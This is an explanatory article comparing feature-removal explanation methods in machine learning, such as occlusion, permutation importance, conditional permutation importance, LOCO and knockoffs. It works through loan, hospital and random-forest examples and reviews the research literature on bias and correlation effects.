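# Single-feature removal explainers: occlusion, prediction difference analysis, permutation importance and feature ablation compared

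## Scoring a feature by taking it away

A single-feature removal explainer measures how much one input matters to a machine-learning model by removing that input, leaving the others in place, and recording how much the model's prediction or error changes. Statisticians and computer-vision researchers arrived at the idea separately between 2001 and 2016. Its main forms are permutation importance, occlusion, prediction difference analysis (PredDiff), and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), also called feature ablation.

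Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, based on income, existing debt, years in the current job, and age. The bank lends only above 0.50, and an applicant who gets 0.42 wants to know why they were refused. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Feature importance explanations*, a lecture for a University of Washington course, list this among the questions people ask whoever trained a model. One way to measure how much the applicant's debt affected the prediction is to work out what the model would have predicted without the debt figure. If that is 0.61, then knowing the debt lowered the prediction by 0.19. Covert and Lee compare this procedure to covering parts of a medical scan and watching whether the doctor's diagnosis changes.

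### The score

Call the model $f$ and its inputs features, numbered 1 to $d$, with $D$ for the full set. One case, such as one applicant, is $x$. Its value for feature $i$ is $x_i$, and $x_{-i}$ stands for all its other values. The true outcome is $y$ (did the applicant repay?), and the loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, squared error for example. Every method in this family then computes

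$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

where $u$ is whatever quantity one has decided to watch. The first term is its value with all the features present, and the second is its value with only feature $i$ gone. The formula comes from Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, who fitted 26 explanation methods into one framework. For the rejected applicant $u$ is the predicted probability, so debt scores 0.42 − 0.61 = −0.19. The minus sign means that the debt pushed the prediction down.

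The formula leaves two things open: what it means for a feature to be gone, and what $u$ is.

### Four ways to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with an input missing. A linear regression needs a number to multiply by each coefficient, and an image classifier needs a full grid of pixels. Leaving the debt field blank will usually produce an error message, not a prediction. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko, who proposed PredDiff in 2008, considered three ways around this, which *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) reviews. One can mark the value as unknown (which few classifiers allow), retrain the classifier without the feature, or simulate the feature's absence by averaging the predictions over values it might have had.

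Researchers have since added many variants, but four conventions cover the main single-feature methods. $F(x_{-i})$ denotes the prediction under each convention when feature $i$ is removed.

The crudest is to overwrite the feature with a fixed *baseline value* $r_i$, such as zero, grey or the mean:

$$F(x_{-i}) = f(x_{-i}, r_i)$$

Occlusion comes from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), who covered parts of photographs with a grey square in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. In the loan model, one might replace an applicant's debt with the average debt or with zero. An applicant with no debt is an unusually good risk, so a baseline of zero will probably make debt look more damaging than a baseline of the mean would.

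*Marginal removal* avoids picking a single value. It draws the feature from its overall distribution, ignores the other features while doing so, and averages the predictions:

$$F(x_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{X_i \sim p(X_i)}\left[f(x_{-i}, X_i)\right]$$

In the loan case, this means running the model once with each past applicant's debt, while keeping the present applicant's income, job and age fixed. In *Random Forests* (2001), Breiman got much the same effect by permuting one column of the data, so that each case received some other case's value.

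*Conditional removal* also draws replacement values, but only from cases that resemble the one in hand:

$$F(x_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}_{X_i \sim p(X_i \mid x_{-i})}\left[f(x_{-i}, X_i)\right]$$

Now the borrowed debts come from people with a similar income, age and time in the job. Nobody knows the exact distribution of debts among such people, and few past applicants will match on everything, so every practical method approximates it. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, shuffle values only within groups of similar cases. Zintgraf and colleagues fill in a removed image patch by sampling pixels that fit the ones around it.

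*Refitting* dispenses with replacement values. One deletes the column, trains a second model $f_{-i}$ on what is left, and uses that:

$$F(x_{-i}) = f_{-i}(x_{-i})$$

Lei, G'Sell and colleagues introduced this method, LOCO, in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2017, first posted in 2016). It compares two models, while the other conventions use only one. The second model may have learned to use income in a way the first never did. *LUCID* (2026) adds that the change in error can come from the lost information or from errors made in refitting, which are hard to separate in practice.

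Whichever convention one picks, $F$ should not depend on the removed feature's old value. Blurring part of an image, a popular alternative, doesn't meet this requirement because, as Covert and colleagues point out, a large smooth object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring.

The choice of convention matters most when features are correlated, meaning that one helps predict another, as income helps predict debt. Depending on the convention, the model either still gets much of the removed feature's information from the correlated feature, or receives a combination that hardly any real applicant has, such as a tiny income with an enormous mortgage.

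### What to watch: one prediction or the error over a dataset

A local score measures a feature's effect on one prediction, which is what the rejected applicant wants to know. A global score measures its effect on the model's performance over a dataset, which the bank's analysts would want to know if they were deciding whether to keep collecting debt figures.

For a local score the usual quantity to watch is the prediction itself, which gives

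$$a_i = f(x) - F(x_{-i})$$

The sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output. With a classifier, $f(x)$ is normally the probability of one chosen class, though some methods rescale it. PredDiff, for example, uses the base-2 logarithm of the odds, $p/(1-p)$. On that scale, a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 is a change of about 1.0, while a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 is a change of only about 0.06, so changes near certainty count for far more than they would as plain differences in probability.

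For a global score one watches the loss. Since a large loss is bad, $u$ is minus the average loss, and the two minus signs work out so that the score is the rise in error when the feature goes:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left[\ell\left(F(x^{(k)}_{-i}), y^{(k)}\right) - \ell\left(f(x^{(k)}), y^{(k)}\right)\right]$$

where $k$ runs over the $n$ cases in a test set. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines LOCO in just this way, with the refitted model in the place of $F$. If the loan model gets 12% of cases wrong, and 17% once someone has shuffled the debts, debt scores five percentage points. That figure carries no information about whether debt raises or lowers anyone's chances. It also requires known outcomes, so nobody can compute it for a loan that has not yet run its course.

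Permutation methods give each case a single replacement value taken from the data and then average the losses, whereas the formulas for marginal and conditional removal average the predictions before computing the loss. Under squared error, averaging the losses gives a score that is, on average, at least as large as averaging the predictions first.

A local score can measure the change in loss instead of the change in prediction. Lei and colleagues compute the extra error on a single case, $|y - f_{-i}(x_{-i})| - |y - f(x)|$, and then take its mean or median over many cases. *LUCID* likewise computes conditional importance, originally a global measure, for single observations. The table gives each method in its usual form.

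| Method | How the feature goes | What one measures | Local or global | Refitting? | Year and field of origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Baseline value (a grey patch, or zeros) | Change in the predicted probability of a class | Local | No | 2013, computer vision |
| PredDiff | Averaging over possible values: marginal in the 2008 version, conditional in the 2017 one | Change in the prediction, as log-odds | Local | No | 2008, machine learning; 2017, extended to images |
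| Permutation importance | Marginal removal, by shuffling one column | Rise in error | Global | No | 2001, statistics |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional removal, by shuffling among similar cases | Rise in error | Global | No | 2008, statistics |
| LOCO (feature ablation) | Refitting without the feature | Rise in error | Global, with a local version | Yes | 2016, statistics |

The methods in this table often give noticeably different results. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) opens with a data scientist who wants to know what drives bicycle rentals. The data cover 731 observations and 12 features, and the model is a random forest (an average over many decision trees) that explains 90% of the variance on test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days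 since the start of 2011 among the top six features, but in different orders.

Two methods can disagree about a feature without either being wrong. Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor with measurements of several biomarkers, who might ask which ones are associated with a disease or whether a particular one is still worth measuring when all the others are available. A biomarker can be associated with the disease but not worth measuring alongside the others, so one score is not enough to answer both questions. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a current R package for these methods, therefore ties each loss-based score to the intervention behind it (permutation, conditional resampling, refitting or averaging out) and does not treat the scores as general measures of statistical dependence.

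### The cost: $d$ removals against $2^d$ subsets

All five methods share a formula and require little computation. They need one removal per feature, plus one evaluation with every feature present. Many other methods remove groups of features together, and $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. The best known of these methods is the Shapley value, a score from game theory that averages a feature's contribution over all the sets of other features it could join. Computing it exactly means evaluating every subset unless the model has special structure to exploit, so people mostly estimate it by sampling.

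For the loan model, the difference between 4 removals and 16 subsets is trivial. The 12 features of the bicycle data require 12 removals compared with 4,096 subsets, and 30 features would require 30 removals compared with more than a billion subsets. Single-feature removal needs fewer evaluations because it tests each feature in only one setting, with all the other features present. Covert and colleagues note that such scores neglect complex interactions as a result.

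A single removal can still take a lot of computation. Occlusion runs the model once per removal. PredDiff runs it several times, because it averages over sampled values. With ten samples per patch, Zintgraf and colleagues needed between 20 and 70 minutes on average to analyse one image, depending on the network. LOCO retrains the model for each removal. Zeiler and Fergus trained their network for about 12 days on a single graphics card, with images of 224 by 224 pixels. Retraining it once for every pixel would have taken about 1,650 years on that card. Hardware has improved a great deal since 2013, but this difference in computation is why LOCO suits tables with a modest number of columns and occlusion suits images.

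### Two names that mislead

Covert and colleagues call permutation importance a "permutation test", a term statisticians use for a kind of significance test. In that test, one shuffles the data many times, in a way that would make no difference if some null hypothesis were true, and checks whether the real data stand out from the shuffled versions. Strobl and colleagues use the term in this older sense when they work out which null hypothesis Breiman's shuffling corresponds to. Permutation importance measures only how much the error rises and comes with no p-value, so a large score is not necessarily statistically significant.

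"Ablation" is worse, because it has at least three meanings. Feature ablation can be another name for LOCO, which refits the model without the feature. Many people also use "ablation" for setting an input to zero in a trained model, which is occlusion with a baseline of zero and involves no retraining. The "ablation study" that Zeiler and Fergus mention in their abstract removes layers of the network without changing the input.

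## Permutation importance in random forests, from 2001

A decision tree sorts cases with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant owes less than $15,000, and gives every case in the same final group the same prediction. A random forest combines the votes of hundreds or thousands of such trees. In Breiman's 2001 design, each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement, and the algorithm chooses each split from a small random subset of the features. Each tree's sample leaves out about a third of the cases, called its *out-of-bag* cases. Because the tree was not trained on these cases, they can be used to test it without extra data.

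### Scoring, shuffling and scoring again

The usual procedure for a random forest goes as follows:

1. Run each tree's out-of-bag cases down that tree and record the error.
2. Shuffle one feature's column among those cases and leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the cases down the same tree again and record the new error.
4. Subtract the old error from the new one, and average the differences over all the trees.

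Suppose one tree in a forest that predicts loan repayment has six out-of-bag applicants. The tree splits on income first. If income is below 50 (in thousands of dollars), it predicts repayment when debt is under 15. If income is 50 or above, it predicts repayment when debt is under 40.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Repaid? | Prediction | Shuffled debt | New prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
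| A | 30 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| B | 35 | 20 | No | No | 50 | No |
| C | 40 | 10 | Yes | Yes | 25 | No |
| D | 60 | 30 | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| E | 70 | 50 | No | No | 20 | Yes |
| F | 80 | 25 | No | Yes | 30 | Yes |

Before the shuffle, the tree misclassifies only F. Afterwards it misclassifies C, E and F, so the error rises from 1/6 to 3/6 and debt scores 33 percentage points on this tree. Another shuffle (20, 10, 5, 50, 25, 30 from top to bottom) would have given five errors and a score of 67 points. With six cases, the score from a single shuffle depends mostly on chance. Averaging over many trees or repeated shuffles reduces this effect. LMU Munich's lecture slides *Permutation Feature Importance (PFI)* average the rise in error over $m$ shuffles.

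In 2001, Breiman pooled the trees' votes rather than averaging over trees. For each case, he collected the votes of all the trees for which it was out-of-bag and compared the majority with the truth. The score was the percentage rise in the error of these pooled votes. According to SAS's *The HPFOREST Procedure*, a software manual, Breiman and Cutler stopped counting misclassifications in 2003 because the count was too volatile with many features. They recommended the margin instead, which is the probability of the true class minus the highest probability among the other classes.

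Breiman tried the method on a forest that predicted the party of 435 members of Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on only that vote misclassified 4.3% of the members, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

On a diabetes dataset, feature 2 scored highest by far, followed by feature 8 and then feature 6. A forest with feature 2 alone had an error of 29.7%. Adding feature 8 lowered this only to 29.4%, while adding feature 6 instead lowered it to 26.4%. Breiman attributed this to feature 8 carrying some of the same information as feature 2. If two useful features are identical, the trees will use each about equally often, and shuffling either one will raise the error by the same amount. But a model that already has one of them gains nothing from the other. A high score therefore does not show that a forest trained without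 the feature would do worse.

### Why shuffling counts as removal

The shuffled column contains the same debts as before, so their mean, spread and range stay the same, and every debt the tree receives is one that somebody actually has. Ewald and colleagues explain that the shuffle destroys the feature's links with the target and with all the other features. In the table, B now owes 50 on an income of 35, although in the original data the larger debts belonged to people with larger incomes.

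Because one shuffle breaks all these links together, a feature can have a positive score without any connection to the target. Ewald and colleagues give a small example. Let the target $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $X_2$ be an exact copy of $X_1$, and let the model predict $X_1 - X_2$. This prediction is always zero, so the average squared error is 1. After $X_1$ is shuffled, the two features no longer cancel, and the error becomes the variance of $Y - \tilde{X}_1 + X_2$, which is 3. So $X_1$ scores 2 while containing no information about $Y$. The model is artificial, but the score describes it correctly, because the model does depend on $X_1$ agreeing with $X_2$.

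A feature can also matter only in combination with another. If the target is whether two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss predicts it alone, but a model that uses both can always be right, and shuffling either one reduces that model's accuracy to chance. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the model may have failed to use an informative feature.

### Model reliance: every pairing, any model

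Breiman's version shuffles the inputs to each tree separately, so it requires a forest or something like one. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs to the finished model, which can then be of any kind. They call their measure *model reliance* and define it as a ratio:

$$MR(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

Here $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the expected loss on ordinary cases, and $e_{\text{switch}}$ is the expected loss when feature $i$ comes from a different, independently drawn case. To estimate the latter, they give each case every other case's value in turn:

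$$\hat{e}_{\text{switch}}(f) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{m \neq k} \ell\left(f(x^{(k)}_{-i}, x^{(m)}_i), y^{(k)}\right)$$

The six applicants give 30 such pairings, and the tree gets 20 of them wrong. That makes $\hat{e}_{\text{switch}} = 2/3$ against an original error of 1/6, so the tree's reliance on debt is 4. This result doesn't depend on a random shuffle, although six applicants are still a tiny sample. The formula leaves out pairings of a case with its own value because they would bias the estimate, whereas an ordinary random shuffle leaves one case unchanged on average.

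Using all pairings soon requires a lot of computation, since 1,000 cases need 999,000 predictions. Fisher and colleagues therefore offer a version that splits the data in half and swaps the feature between the halves, which needs only 1,000. In the table, A would swap debts with D, B with E, and C with F. The tree then makes four errors in six predictions, which happens to match the result of the full calculation.

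A reliance of 1 means that scrambling the feature leaves the loss unchanged, and 2 means that it doubles the loss. Values below 1 are possible, for instance if the model treats a feature as raising the target when it actually lowers it. One could also subtract $e_{\text{orig}}$ instead of dividing by it, and Fisher and colleagues show that many of their results carry over. But the choice affects comparisons between models, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 20% to 40% have the same ratio but differ by 1 and 20 percentage points.

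Any such score describes one model, while another model that predicts equally well may rely on other features. Fisher and colleagues' main proposal is to report the lowest and highest reliance among all the models in some class that have an expected loss within $\epsilon$ of a reference model's. They applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary model for predicting reoffending, by studying models that predict COMPAS scores. They concluded that race, sex and their unmeasured proxies were probably not the dominant factors in those scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one well-performing model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check directly.

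### Training data or held-out data

Breiman shuffles the feature's values among out-of-bag cases, but with other models the user must choose between training data and held-out data. The score on training data measures how much the model used the feature to fit those cases, including any noise it memorised, while the score on held-out data measures how much the feature helps with new cases.

Importance measured on training data can differ a lot from importance measured on new data. Suppose the bank's data include a random reference number for each applicant, and someone grows a single tree until it makes no errors on the training cases. Some of the last splits may well use the reference number. Shuffling it in the training data will then produce errors, and the number will look important. Among new applicants, the reference number is just noise, so shuffling it does not change the expected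 error.

Held-out data are safer for learning what predicts repayment. Training data can still be used to study what the model has learned, and comparing the two scores may reveal overfitting. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can also give a good estimate of a model's reliance on a feature in new cases, if the class of models is simple enough for the sample size.

### Features with many categories

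By the mid-2000s, biologists were using forest scores to choose genes and genetic markers for further study. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues tested whether the scores were suitable for this in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (2007). They simulated 120 cases with a two-class target and five independent features: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. They repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

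When no feature was related to the target, the permutation scores of all five features averaged about zero, as they should. But the 20-category feature's scores varied far more from run to run than the others' did. A researcher has only one dataset, and in it a useless feature with many categories can easily get the highest score.

Strobl and colleagues then made the two-category feature informative by lowering the probability of one class from 0.5 in one category and raising it by the same amount in the other. The table gives the share of runs in which this feature had the highest unscaled permutation score, for the standard forest and for their recommended alternative.

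| Shift in probability | Standard forest | Alternative forest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19% | 37% |
| 0.10 | 41% | 73% |
| 0.15 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.20 | 93% | 99% |

At the weakest signal, the standard forest did no better than picking one of the five features at random, which would succeed 20% of the time.

The problem starts when the trees are grown, because features with more categories offer more ways to split the cases. A feature with two categories offers one split, one with four offers seven, and one with 20 offers 524,287. With so many possible splits, some will look good by chance. Features with many categories therefore appear in more trees and nearer the top, where shuffling them redirects more cases and changes the error more in either direction. Sampling with replacement adds to the effect because duplicated cases exaggerate accidental patterns. The alternative forest, which Strobl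 and colleagues ran with the R function cforest, samples without replacement and chooses features by a significance test that accounts for the number of categories.

### Correlated features: inflated or diluted scores

Correlation between features causes a separate problem, and the early studies appear to disagree about the direction of its effect. Archer and Kimes addressed gene-expression data, which have many candidate genes and few samples, in *Empirical characterization of random forest variable importance measures* (2008). According to the summary in Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives* (2019), the forest did better when the features that affect the target were uncorrelated with the noise features.

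Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, found inflated importance scores when features were correlated. They simulated 500 datasets of 2,000 cases, with a target equal to a weighted sum of 12 features plus noise, and grew 5,000 trees on each. Features 1 to 4 had correlations of 0.9 with each other and weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. The other eight were uncorrelated. Features 5, 6 and 7 had weights of −5, −5 and −2, and features 8 to 12 had weights of zero.

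Feature 4 has no effect of its own, but it is positively correlated with its neighbours, so a regression on feature 4 alone gives it a slope of 0.9 × (5 + 5 + 2) = 10.8. Feature 5, which does affect the target, gets a slope of only −5. The first split in a tree compares features one at a time, so it favours the correlated group, and feature 4 ends up in influential positions where shuffling it makes the predictions worse. As a result, the correlated features scored higher than uncorrelated ones with weights of the same size. When the algorithm could choose among eight features at each split instead of one, the scores of features 3 and 4 fell relative to those of features with larger weights.

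When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the weights to zero, the correlated features scored a negligible 0.014 or so higher than the others. Correlation inflates a feature's score only if it is correlated with a feature that affects the outcome. Hooker and Mentch later attributed much of the inflation to extrapolation. Strobl and colleagues had already proposed in 2008 to reduce it by shuffling a feature's values within groups of similar cases.

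In simulations that Toloşi and Lengauer reported in 2011, the more correlated features a group contained, the lower each member's importance became, in random forests and in several other kinds of model. To see why, suppose every tree has one split and uses one of four identical copies of a useful feature. Each copy appears in about a quarter of the trees. Shuffling one copy affects only those trees, so its average score is about a quarter of what the feature would get without copies. Under Breiman's original pooled voting, the score would be zero, because the other three quarters of the trees would still decide every vote.

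These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Nicodemus and colleagues compared correlated features with uncorrelated ones of equal weight, in a group whose weights all had the same sign. Toloşi and Lengauer compared features from smaller and larger groups. Adding a correlated feature with its own effect strengthens the whole group, while adding a redundant copy only divides the existing signal among more features.

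Nicodemus and colleagues doubt that inflated scores are always a fault. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are correlated, so in a whole-genome scan a cluster of high scores can help to locate the variant that matters, even if most of the variants in the cluster score highly only because they are correlated with it. The same scores would mislead someone who wants to know which of four correlated features has an effect of its own.

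### Testing a score by shuffling the target

Strobl and colleagues' 2007 results show that chance alone produces larger scores for some features than for others, which makes it hard to say how large a score must be to be meaningful. In *Permutation importance*, Altmann, Toloşi and colleagues (2010) measure the scores that chance produces for each feature. They shuffle the target column, retrain the model and record every feature's importance. Repeating this many times gives each feature a distribution of scores under no association with the target. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a score at least as high as the real one. A feature with 20 categories gets a wide distribution, so it needs a higher score to be significant. In their simulations, uninformative features did not receive significant p-values, and the method recovered the informative ones.

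Shuffling the target leaves the correlations among the features intact, because every case keeps its own row of feature values. It also prevents the test from distinguishing a feature that has its own effect from one that is only correlated with such a feature. Feature 4 in the simulation by Nicodemus and colleagues would very probably pass, because its correlation with the target is 0.79.

The method works with any importance measure. The R function *pimp* applies it to permutation importance and, by default, shuffles the feature 50 times for each score. *Variable Importance Scores* (2021) uses target shuffling to check importance measures for bias. It shuffles the target in a COVID dataset 1,000 times, and an unbiased measure should then give all the features about the same average score. Only three of the methods compared did so.

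Shuffling the target 100 times adds computing time because it means training 100 more forests. Running many tests is also a problem, since about 50 of 1,000 useless genes will pass at the 5% level by chance. *ShadowVIMP*, a permutation-based selection method from 2026, includes a correction for multiple testing.

### What current software computes

Programs differ in how they calculate permutation importance. Debian's *importance.Rd*, the help page for the R package randomForest, describes averaging the per-tree differences and dividing by their standard deviation. Minitab averages each case's out-of-bag predictions over the forest before computing the error, which is closer to what Breiman did in 2001. Strobl and colleagues and Nicodemus and colleagues both point out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the score depend on the number of trees, so growing a larger forest on the same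 data can make a feature look more important. Nicodemus and colleagues also found that this scaling favoured correlated features even when no feature predicted the target, and they recommend the unscaled score.

The user guide for scikit-learn, a Python library, warns that when one of two correlated features is shuffled, the model can still get much of the same information from the other, so both may score low even though they matter. The guide suggests clustering correlated features and keeping one from each cluster. This deals with the dilution, but if a user keeps only feature 4 from its cluster, that feature will still be a proxy for another.

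## Conditional permutation importance, from 2008

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues used an example about hospitals to argue for a different way of shuffling. Hospitals with more complications after surgery also tend to have more deaths. This correlation disappeared when Silber and Rosenbaum accounted for how ill the patients were, because hospitals that treat many serious cases have more of both. Once the severity of patients' illnesses is known, the complication rate therefore adds little or nothing to a prediction of the death rate, but a random forest may still give it a high permutation score.

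They began by working out which hypothesis ordinary shuffling tests. Let $Z$ stand for all the features except $X_i$, and let $\perp$ mean "is independent of". Shuffling $X_i$ across all the cases leaves the distribution of the data unchanged only if

$$X_i \perp (Y, Z)$$

A positive score is evidence against this hypothesis, but it may mean only that complications are related to severity. An analyst usually wants to know whether the feature adds anything once the others are known. The matching hypothesis is

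$$X_i \perp Y \mid Z$$

Strobl and colleagues test this hypothesis by shuffling $X_i$ only among cases with similar values of $Z$. The shuffled values keep their relationship with the other features and lose only the part of their relationship with the target that those features don't explain. If $X_i$ is unrelated to the other features, this method and ordinary shuffling give the same result.

### Shuffling within cells

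Strobl and colleagues take the groups of similar cases from the forest itself. For each tree, the procedure is:

1. Choose the features to condition on. In their experiments, these were all the features that had a correlation of at least 0.2 with $X_i$.
2. Collect the cut points that the tree already uses for those features.
3. Extend each cut across the whole range of the data, which produces a grid of cells. (In the tree itself, most cuts apply only within one branch.)
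4. Measure the tree's accuracy on its out-of-bag cases, shuffle $X_i$ within each cell, and measure the accuracy again.

The loss of accuracy, averaged over all the trees, is the conditional permutation importance.

Suppose a tree in a random forest predicts whether a hospital's death rate is high. Each split can use only some of the features, so this tree had to split on complications before severity. It predicts a high death rate if complications follow more than 10% of operations. Otherwise, it predicts one only if the patients' illnesses are severe. Its single cut on severity creates two cells of four hospitals each.

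| Hospital | Illnesses | Complications | Death rate | Prediction | Shuffled across all hospitals | Shuffled within cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Mild | 4% | Low | Low | 14%: High | 12%: High |
| Q | Mild | 6% | Low | Low | 6%: Low | 4%: Low |
| R | Mild | 8% | Low | Low | 18%: High | 6%: Low |
| S | Mild | 12% | Low | High | 9%: Low | 8%: Low |
| T | Severe | 9% | High | High | 8%: High | 16%: High |
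| U | Severe | 14% | High | High | 4%: High | 9%: High |
| V | Severe | 16% | High | High | 12%: High | 18%: High |
| W | Severe | 18% | High | High | 16%: High | 14%: High |

Before shuffling, the tree misclassifies only S, an error of 1/8. After the ordinary shuffle it misclassifies P and R instead, so the error rises to 2/8. The importance of complications is therefore 12.5 percentage points, which is also the average over all possible shuffles. Shuffling only within cells always gives the 12% to exactly one of the four hospitals with mild cases, so the tree still makes one error and the importance of complications is zero.

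A feature keeps more of its score under conditional shuffling if it carries information that the other features lack. In the loan tree, the cut at an income of 50 splits the six applicants into two cells of three. Averaged over all possible shuffles, debt scores 42 points when shuffled freely and 33 when shuffled within the cells, because income alone does not identify which applicants in a cell owe the most.

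### The first experiments

Strobl and colleagues tested the method on a 12-feature regression that Nicodemus and colleagues later reused. Features 1 to 4 are correlated and features 5 to 8 are not. The weights in the two groups differ only in sign, so a score that depended only on the size of the weights would show the same pattern in both.

Across 500 simulated datasets, ordinary shuffling gave the correlated group importance scores that were far too high. With shuffling inside cells, features 1 and 2 scored almost the same as features 5 and 6. The scores of features 3 and 4 fell but stayed above those of their uncorrelated counterparts. Strobl and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the trees' tendency to select correlated features in early splits, which a new way of shuffling cannot undo.

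In other settings, the scores of features 1 and 2 were no longer close to those of features 5 and 6. When Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees and let each split choose among three or eight features, features 5 and 6 had higher conditional scores than features 1 and 2, and their scores varied widely between datasets. In *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, Debeer and Strobl (2020) found that features 1 and 2 scored higher than features 5 and 6 with 200 cases and lower with 1,000. They conclude that the score describes what a feature contributes to a particular forest and does not estimate a coefficient in the process that produced the data.

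Strobl and colleagues also used real data on 310 amino-acid sequences to predict whether each one binds to a target molecule. The 104 features were 13 properties, such as volume and polarity, at each of eight positions. Polarity at position three ranked 11th with ordinary shuffling and 7th with conditional shuffling. A property labelled h2y8 went from 8th to 9th, and flexibility at position eight went from 9th to 8th. These two are correlated with influential features, while polarity at position three is correlated only with features that have little influence. The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small, and nobody knows the true ranking.

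### The 2020 revision

Debeer and Strobl found four problems with the original software, the R package `party`. It was slow, it could miss non-linear relationships between features, it conditioned on more features as the sample grew, and its scores were unstable across simulated datasets.

Most of this came from the first step of the procedure. The software used the whole dataset to test each pair of features for association, and conditioned on a feature if one minus the p-value exceeded a threshold. The default threshold was 0.2, so a p-value below 0.8 was enough, and two unrelated features would pass about 80% of the time. A forest might condition on several irrelevant features in one dataset and on none in the next. For two continuous features, the test detected only linear relationships, so it could overlook a feature that was the square of another. With 1,000 cases, though, a correlation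 of 0.09 was enough to pass even at a threshold of 0.995.

Their replacement, the package permimp, chooses the conditioning features separately for each tree. It divides every feature into categories at the tree's cut points and applies a chi-squared test, which can detect any relationship between categories. The default threshold is now 0.95, so unrelated features should pass only about 5% of the time. The dependence on sample size is weaker but still there. On the amino-acid data, permimp was on average more than ten times faster than party.

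Debeer and Strobl also use the threshold to control how much the method conditions on. At 1 it conditions on nothing and gives ordinary permutation importance. Lowering the threshold adds conditioning features, but below about 0.8 this mostly shrank the scores without changing their pattern. At 0 the method conditions on everything, and the grid can become too fine to be useful. In one of their simulations, most cells held a single out-of-bag case, which had no other case to swap values with, and the scores became small and random.

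### Replacing the grid with a model of the feature

The grid comes from the cut points of a tree, so the original method works only with forests. Later methods drop the grid and train a separate model to generate plausible values of the feature from the other features. In a simple version, a regression on income, age and job tenure might predict that an applicant owes $30,000. The method adds the prediction error of another randomly chosen applicant and replaces the applicant's actual debt with the total. Any type of model can then make a prediction using the replacement value.

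Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, a preprint of an article published in 2021, generate the replacements as *knockoffs*. These are synthetic copies of the features with two properties. Exchanging any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, and the knockoffs carry no information about the target beyond what the real features carry. For each held-out case, Watson and Wright subtract the loss with the real value from the loss with the knockoff. The mean of these differences is the *conditional predictive impact*. (It shares the abbreviation CPI with conditional permutation importance, which is a nuisance for anyone searching the literature.)

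Unlike the 2008 score, this one comes with a p-value. For large samples, Watson and Wright divide the mean difference by its standard error and apply a one-sided t-test. For small samples, they use an exact test, which swaps the two losses in every possible combination of cases and counts how often the mean difference is at least as large as the observed one. They tested the method on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 cases, using a linear regression, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. The false positive rate stayed at the intended 5% with all four models. The test also detected strong effects reliably, except with the linear regression when the effects were non-linear.

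The choice of model also affects the result on real data. For Boston house prices, the share of homes built before 1940 significantly improved a support vector machine's predictions but had almost no effect on a linear regression's. Watson and Wright suggest that the age of the homes interacts with the number of rooms, which a plain linear regression would miss.

Good knockoffs are hard to generate. Watson and Wright needed about 49 hours for a dataset of 13,064 genes, and they acknowledge that the test can fail if the knockoffs are poor or the model is badly specified. They also cite Shah and Peters's theorem that no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution, so any such method must make assumptions about the data.

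Knockoffs must remain valid under every possible exchange, a stricter condition than importance scores require, since a single removal replaces only one feature. Blesch, Koenen and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests*, therefore estimate the distribution of the features directly. They shuffle every column separately to make fake data and train a random forest to tell real cases from fake ones. They then generate better fakes from the forest's final groups, train a new forest to tell these from the real cases, and repeat until the forest does no better than guessing. At that point, the features should be roughly independent within each group. To replace an applicant's debt, the method picks a group, giving more weight to those that match the applicant's other features, and samples a debt from it.

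A single fitted forest can supply replacement values for any feature, given any selection of the others. Blesch and colleagues applied this to hourly bicycle rentals. The hour, temperature and humidity all lost much of their importance when the replacement values depended on the other features, while the importance of whether it was a working day barely changed. Conditioning on the season alone greatly reduced the importance of temperature, which is reasonable, since the season already gives a good idea of how warm it is.

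*Semi-knockoffs* describes a test that uses two regressions for each feature. For debt, the first predicts the amount from the applicant's other features, and the second also uses whether the applicant repaid. Adding a randomly chosen error from the same regression to each prediction gives a replacement value for debt. If debt contains no information about repayment beyond the other features, the two replacements follow the same distribution, and neither should give systematically better predictions of repayment. If it does, the second replacement will tend to be closer to the real debt and produce a smaller loss. A Wilcoxon test checks for this pattern using the ranks of the differences between paired losses.

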